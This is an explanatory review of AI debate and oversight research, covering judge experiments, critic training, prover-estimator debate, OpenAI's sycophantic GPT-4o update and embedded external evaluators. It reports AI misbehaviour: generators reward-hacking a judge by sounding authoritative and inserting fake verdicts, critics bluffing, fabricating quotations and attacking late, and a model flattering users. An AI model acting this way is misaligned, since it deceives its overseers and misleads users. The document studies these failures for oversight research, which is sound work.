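If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore makes the verdict more accurate when individual judges are usually right, and less accurate when they are usually wrong.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate, but had never met, into 72 groups of three and combining their answers afterwards. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, the best result in the human experiments. In the three experiments that supplied these judgements, about 59% of people were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time,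 so the groups did roughly as well as simple voting should.

Weighting votes by confidence made only two more of the 72 groups correct, which is weak evidence that it helps. The 65.3% is also an average of two very different results. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, but 44.4% of the time where most had started with the mistaken one. An organisation therefore can't rely on a vote to correct a misconception that all three judges share.

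Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. In another experiment, 127 people judged a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. The debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. After the discussion it was 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the debate with two AI systems instead, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. It therefore seems better to collect judges' votes before they talk to each other.

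### Results with AI judges

AI judges would make debate much cheaper, but they don't benefit from it as consistently as people do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task they tried. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, the results were mixed.

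The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study also had no hidden text to learn about. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (not quite a statistically significant drop). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Models that already know the right answer have little to gain from a debate and can be persuaded to choose a wrong one.

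The researchers also told some models to hold mistaken general beliefs and respond from that viewpoint, but to change their minds if given strong enough reasons. Under these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. Because the instructions conflict, some failures may show how a model interpreted them rather than how well it judged the arguments.

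Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion tended to harm panels of copies of one model, because members gave in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven with different models and assigned personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The study doesn't show whether the different models or the personalities caused the improvement.

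According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is consistent with the benefit seen when the text is hidden from the judge, and with the larger gains among people who know little about the subject.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

People may be harder to persuade on a subject they have argued about for years. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one or both sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions.

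Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 consultancies, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy in final accuracy was large for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was under five points and not significant. The sceptics' first answers were almost as accurate as the mainstream group's, so holding sceptical views did not mean being wrong about these claims. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about people whose general beliefs usually lead them to the wrong answer, like the mistaken group in Carro and colleagues' study.

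Debate also gave judges a more realistic sense of how likely they were to be right than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

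### Accepting valid criticism and rejecting false criticism

Overall accuracy combines how often judges accept valid criticism of a wrong initial answer with how often they reject false criticism of a right one. The published percentages are detailed enough to separate the two.

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
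| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

In both studies, debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did. Debate did better because far fewer people gave up a right answer (last column).

In 223 of the consultancies in Rahman and colleagues' data, the consultant opposed the judge's first answer and so acted as a critic with no defender to reply. Judges accepted 75% of these criticisms when they were valid and 51% when they were false. In debates, where somebody also defended the judge's first answer, judges accepted 45% of valid criticisms and 15% of false ones. Adding a defender made judges reject more criticism of both kinds. It also helped them slightly to tell the two apart, as the gap between the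 acceptance rates grew from 24 to 30 percentage points.

Whether this caution is worth having depends on how often the first answer is right. If that share is q, the expected accuracy in per cent is:

critic alone: 49q + 75(1 − q)

debate: 85q + 45(1 − q)

Debate gives the better result when more than about 46% of judges' first answers are right. In this study about 63% were right, which favoured debate. The calculation assumes that the critic attacks every first answer. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so another experiment should test it. But it suggests that an organisation that adds a defender should also measure how many valid criticisms its judges then reject, which was more than half in these debates.

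### Why the experiments disagree

The disagreement is less puzzling once the comparison groups are side by side.

| Study | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (two turns) | The same story and quotations, without arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | A human consultant, wrong half the time | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | An AI consultant, wrong half the time | 78% | 88% |
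| Khan and colleagues | No evidence at all | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The judges' own first answers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | The judges' own first answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The type of question can't explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit, because Michael and Khan and their colleagues used the same collection of questions. The studies differed in the judge's access to evidence, and people who can already see the relevant quotations gain little from arguments about them.

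The number of turns seems to matter less than Parrish and colleagues first suspected, since adding rebuttals didn't help their judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. On hard questions, they were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% when they saw separate cases from consultants for both answers, and 65.7% with debate. More than half of debate's gain over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. None of these experiments randomly varied the number of rounds for people who couldn't see the text, and some judges in Michael and colleagues' study stopped too early, which suggests that a reply sometimes matters.

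Consultancy is also an unusually weak alternative to compare with debate. A judge who always believes a consultant that is wrong half the time will be right half the time, while one who always believes an AI that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time. Beating consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate beats ordinary AI advice. The judges also had no reason to trust one debater more than the other, so the debate experiments don't cover the situation that Recchia and colleagues studied, in which people know that the AI is usually right.

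## Can a false criticism persuade the judge?

In the debate experiments, false criticism persuaded people less often than true criticism did, but most of the AI debaters had not been trained to persuade a particular judge. Training AI systems through debate rewards them for winning, so if false criticism sometimes wins, training can produce more of it.

### Changing the style of an argument

In a study by Liu and colleagues, 369 participants moved towards whichever side used a rhetorical device. The researchers built 68 debates from four published detective puzzles. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, to describe the events, make its accusation and reply, and neither could invent facts. Each participant read one debate and earned a $0.50 bonus for choosing the culprit.

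Four of the debates were plain. In the other 64, a language model rewrote the accusation and reply of either the right or the wrong side in one of four styles.

| Style | What changed | Shift towards the altered side, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The speaker kept returning to one early fact | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | The speaker used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
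| Jargon | The speaker described ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | The speaker added a second reason and more facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The overall shift is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .002). No single style had a significant effect, partly because only 72 to 76 people read each one. Length had the largest estimated effect, but it is the hardest to call a trick. The longer arguments contained a second relevant reason, and a judge isn't necessarily wrong to find two reasons more convincing than one.

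The altered styles seem to have helped only second speakers. When both arguments were plain, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker's suspect. That share was 49.7% when the second speaker's argument was in an altered style, and 66.9% when the first speaker's was. The 8.6 points are about half the difference between those last two figures. Since only 72 people read the plain debates, this pattern could be chance.

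Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if at least one of six AI judges switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Because they selected the debates for persuasiveness, the experiment doesn't measure how much a typical piece of jargon sways people. But it suggests that a search using AI judges can find arguments that sway people too, and training a debater to win is a much longer search of that kind.

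Participants were poor at spotting the altered arguments. When asked afterwards, 55% of those who had read an altered debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the altered side. They chose that side's suspect less often than other participants (48% vs. 63%), but were no better at finding the culprit (52% vs. 51%). Distrusting an argument because of its style helps when the argument is wrong but does equal harm when it is right.

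Experience judging debates didn't clearly help either, and the most confident participants were right less than half the time. Participants who said they had relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But most of them had read the two easier stories. In one of those stories, they did much better than the others (85% against 25%), but in the other they did worse (63% against 76%).

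People were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%) than second (41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first. But each story had a fixed order, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two. The innocent suspects may have looked guiltier in the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second.

### Training a critic to win

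Liu and colleagues told the AI which style to use. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead examined what AI debaters learn when they are simply rewarded for winning. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit mistakes in the scoring, so that scores rise without the work getting better. When the scorer is a judge, researchers also call it judge hacking.

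Kenton and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, used problems similar to those in a difficult American school mathematics competition. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The generator reasons in private and then writes a solution that the critic and the judge can see.
2. The critic reads the solution and argues against it.
3. A weaker model, which the researchers never retrain, reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
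4. The generator receives the share of votes in its favour as its reward, and the critic receives the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

One model served as both generator and critic under different instructions, and training updated it in both roles. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure this model's progress. For comparison, they trained one generator with the same judge and no critic, and another whose reward was based on the correct answers.

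Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small and rests on four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic really raised the peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is too high because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

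The critic made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while the solutions became less accurate. The generator had learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed and to insert text made to look like somebody else's verdict. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This would be valuable on tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, because the developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so when to stop training.

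Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A judge that accepts 72 of 80 right answers and 18 of 20 wrong ones is correct in 74 of 100 verdicts, but it scores 0 because it accepts 90% of both kinds. In the experiment, the judge's score fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

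The critic may not fully explain this. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking, and a run without a critic at the same lower rate would show by how much.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

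In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, report in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

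The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. They did not limit the length of its private reasoning. Training went similarly under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

A 150-word limit, like the 175-word limit on letters to *The New England Journal of Medicine*, may leave too little room to explain a subtle flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that it blocks some substantive criticism.

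The limit did not make the critic honest. In most runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for getting solutions rejected. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of its objections identified steps that the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. It also used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

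Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the critic, so false criticism matters only if it makes the generator worse.

An invented example shows how training can benefit from a critic that makes the judge's verdicts worse. Suppose that 75% of answers are right and that the judge accepts answers at these rates:

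| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reward gained by being right | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 75% |
| With a critic | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 65% |

The critic doubles the generator's reward for being right, because it lowers the judge's acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. But it also persuades the judge to reject many more right answers, so fewer verdicts are correct. That might be acceptable in training, but it would be bad for the manager with the supplier report, who needs the right verdict on one report and would have a 40% chance of rejecting it if it were sound.

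### Why critics behaved differently in other experiments

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The generator became more accurate in that study too, but the critic learned to raise false objections. It condemned right and wrong solutions alike in strong, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

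Both experiments show that training with a critic can improve the generator, but their results differ on whether the judge stays reliable. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can win more often only by persuading the judge to reject right answers. Wells and colleagues also let critics write several hundred words and used a small model as their main judge.

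Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the judge's strength matters. When they stopped their judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, even making up quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply made this judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of two-turn debate with the normal judge. A reply had not helped the normal judge.

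It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little. That study selected the best of many outputs instead of retraining the model. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so they concluded that the critic had to learn alongside the generator.

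An untrained critic has no incentive to raise a false objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes an experiment in which untrained critics were free to agree with a solution. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model was both solver and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. The experiment compared this setup with a form of consultancy in which the solver defended its own answer with no critic.

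The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For one kind of answer, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure for right answers and for wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. Adding a critic raised it by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Most of these critics' mistakes were failures to object to a wrong answer. CriticGPT invented bugs without having an opponent to beat, so incentives can't be the only cause of false objections. But rewarding a critic for every rejection clearly gives it more incentive to make false objections.

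Success required a critic that could classify answers better than the judge and a judge that checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful even if the critic never lies.

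Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful pairs also contained the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

A critic that can identify correct answers may still have trouble persuading the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. Both problems would also make valid criticism less effective outside training.

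### When nobody can point to the flaw

All these critics could name an error if they found one. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a harder problem that arose when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither side could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

Prime numbers provide an example of this. A quick test can prove that a very large number is not prime, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers, without revealing those numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean finding a factor, and no known method can do that quickly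 for a large enough number.

The method that Irving and colleagues used for counting primes fails here because the honest debater can only guess which range the judge should check. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 steps at random gives a 2% chance of finding it.

The valid criticism is then "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't say where". A dishonest critic can make the same objection to a sound argument. Long arguments are especially vulnerable because small doubts about each step add up. If an argument depends on 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 37% sure of the conclusion. A critic can defend that doubt without naming an error, even if every step is correct.

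Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell these situations apart. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the flawed one. The judge can't identify the flawed argument by its length or complexity, because an honest expert may also need a long argument to explain something to a layperson.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that doesn't require the critic to locate the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

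In the last round, if the prover has said that the estimate was too low, its reward is:

1 − estimate, if the claim is true

−estimate, if the claim is false

Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it gains nothing on average from hiding the flaw. The estimator can also give the conclusion a probability of zero, because the conclusion needs all ten claims to be true. But if all ten are true and the prover knows it, the prover gains 0.1 every time it says 90% is too low.

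In code review, this would let a reviewer who can't find a bug still say that the evidence was too weak. The programmer would have to supply more tests until the reviewer's doubts were no longer reasonable.

The drawback is that the procedure may reject sound arguments. An estimator can defeat a prover by giving many claims slightly low probabilities, so the theory's guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only to stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable, for a given number ρ, if whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing as a result.

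They give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so ρ = 4. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing. If an argument has 100 essential steps, ρ can be 100, so even a 1% chance of error in each step leaves no guarantee about the conclusion. Many sound mathematical proofs have this form. When the only available argument is unstable, the procedure rejects it whether it is right or wrong.

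The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, but it requires the estimator to have somewhat more computing power than the prover. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so that number has to stay small. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error. Three people who are now among the paper's authors found and fixed it.

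The theorem also guarantees only that good strategies exist, not that a language model will learn them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, using questions about long texts with answers they could verify. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still reported misaligned incentives.

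## When do organisations act on what their red teams report?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice is called sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway, finished the rollout on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's unusually frank *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to overrule this valid warning.

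### Why the warning was easy to overrule

No tester explicitly reported sycophancy in this update, although people at OpenAI had discussed it in GPT-4o for a while. The testers were experienced staff who knew how the company wanted its models to behave and spent a lot of time talking to each new one. Some were more worried about tone and style. A manager who hears that a model feels off has no particular fault to look up or ask an engineer to fix.

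The evidence in favour of release was much more specific. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and that testers can start to wonder whether they are imagining a problem. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

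Those results contained little information about sycophancy, because OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model. OpenAI had also just added those ratings to the rewards it used to train the update. If people like being flattered, training on their ratings produces flattery, and an A/B test based on the same ratings then scores it well.

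Suppose, for example, that 10% of updates have a serious behaviour problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it has a serious problem rises from 10% to 25%. If 90% of sound updates but only 30% of bad ones do well in the A/B test, a good result brings that chance back down to 10%. But if users like the bad updates just as much as the sound ones, a good result leaves the chance at 25%, and the company would be wrong to discount the testers' warning because of it.

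OpenAI's rules also favoured release. Failing a safety test could block a launch, but those tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. Nobody had to show that the updated model's personality was acceptable, so the testers had to persuade OpenAI to hold the update back.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. The promise matters more than the tests for flaws that nobody has identified yet, but OpenAI didn't say how many testers would have to be uneasy,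 or how uneasy, to stop a release.

Such a threshold would be hard to choose from one case. OpenAI didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about nearly every update, overruling the testers was a sensible habit that failed once, but if they rarely had doubts, it was a much worse mistake.

### Appointed critics and people who really disagree

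OpenAI's testers believed what they said. A red team attacks a plan because somebody has asked it to. In that way it is much like a devil's advocate, a group member assigned to argue against the group's preferred choice. The role guarantees that somebody will object and protects that person from resentment, but it also gives everyone else a reason to discount the objection.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In one version, the group knew that the advocate really held the view, so assigning the role seems to have weakened the effect. In a companion experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more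 arguments for their original position.

A dissenter can help a group make a better decision without being right, because the others have to examine more of the evidence. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate stood out only if they pooled it. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started with a real disagreement did significantly better, even when nobody had initially preferred the best candidate.

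*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) also found that real dissent worked better than appointed dissent. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, members who really disagreed reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

Organisations still have reasons to keep red teams. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they simply received an expert's recommendation. An organisation may also have no sincere dissenter, or none willing to speak. The participants in these experiments didn't have to work for the people they contradicted. In a company, the protection of an assigned role may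 be worth some loss of influence.

Companies could ask which employees already doubt a release and give them time and authority to investigate. AI critics instructed to attack every plan can't replace these employees.

### How junior pilots challenge captains

Airlines have studied for decades what happens when a subordinate notices a mistake. In January 1982, the first officer of Air Florida Flight 90 remarked several times during take-off from Washington that an instrument reading didn't seem right. The captain said it was right, and the first officer conceded that maybe it was. Ice had caused the instruments to overstate the engines' thrust. The plane hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died. The first officer had noticed a real problem, but like OpenAI's testers he described it as something that seemed wrong, and he never said that they should stop.

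In *The Quantitative Study of Communicative Success*, Linde (1988) analysed cockpit conversations and found that crew members softened what they said to superiors, and that softened suggestions were less likely to succeed. In *Error-Challenging Strategies*, Fischer and Orasanu (2000) asked pilots what they would say to a colleague who was making a mistake. Captains tended to give orders, while first officers tended to hint. Yet pilots of both ranks thought the most effective challenges were statements of what the crew needed to do, such as "we need to turn right about now", rather than orders or hints. The pilots were judging imagined flights, so their answers don't show what would work in a real emergency.

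The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. It found that in 31 of them, crew members failed to monitor or challenge one another's errors. We can't infer from this how often a challenge prevents an accident, because the review left out flights that landed safely.

Airlines responded with crew resource management, training in communication and shared decision-making that teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. Telling people to be assertive doesn't seem to be enough. In *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness*, Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker (1996) found that other kinds of training improved people's attitudes, but people behaved more assertively only after training that included practice and feedback.

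In *Team Training in the Skies*, Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 accounts of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that an airline would need many years of data to see a difference, and aircraft and procedures also improve over that time.

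A tester could borrow the pilots' preferred wording. Instead of saying that a model feels off, they might say, "It praised a dangerous plan in six of my 20 conversations, and we need to test for that before release." This gives the manager a number to check and an action to take. But testers may not always be able to be this specific, and a rule requiring it would have silenced the people who noticed something wrong with GPT-4o.

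### Who may publish, redact or delay

Outside evaluators' careers don't depend on a manager's approval, and some can publish if the company ignores them, much as critics of research papers turned to blogs and PubPeer. But their findings have often come too late to change much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside companies throughout development.

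Two companies began such arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto the team's conclusions. However, it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

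A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, have described their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed topics, for four months | Selected models and tests, for six weeks |
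| What the evaluator publishes | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| What the company may have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

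Evaluators' freedom to publish their conclusions is less useful if the evidence has to stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have drawn different conclusions from it.

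Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, which she said was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If publishing the details would help competitors develop AI faster, withholding them may have a safety benefit as well as a commercial one. But Anthropic decides which details to withhold, and it has a commercial interest in that decision.

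In Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*| 

the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules and publish only a verdict, but an AI evaluator has no comparable rules, so readers have more need of the evidence.

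Even so, outside review can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 didn't adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research. METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and said it would publish another if the revised version materially affected its opinions. This gave Anthropic a public reason to make the changes. But a company gives up much less by rewriting an argument than by delaying a model, so this case doesn't show how Anthropic would respond if METR asked for a delay.

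METR later disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold that the company had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Publication lets readers see this disagreement, but doesn't settle it.

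OpenAI has more control over whether its evaluators can publish what they learn from staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also lets it withhold confirmation of an employee's valid criticism.

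NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who isn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that evaluators need employees to tell them what they are missing. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December Apollo was warning that the limits might prevent it from answering the questions it had set out to investigate.

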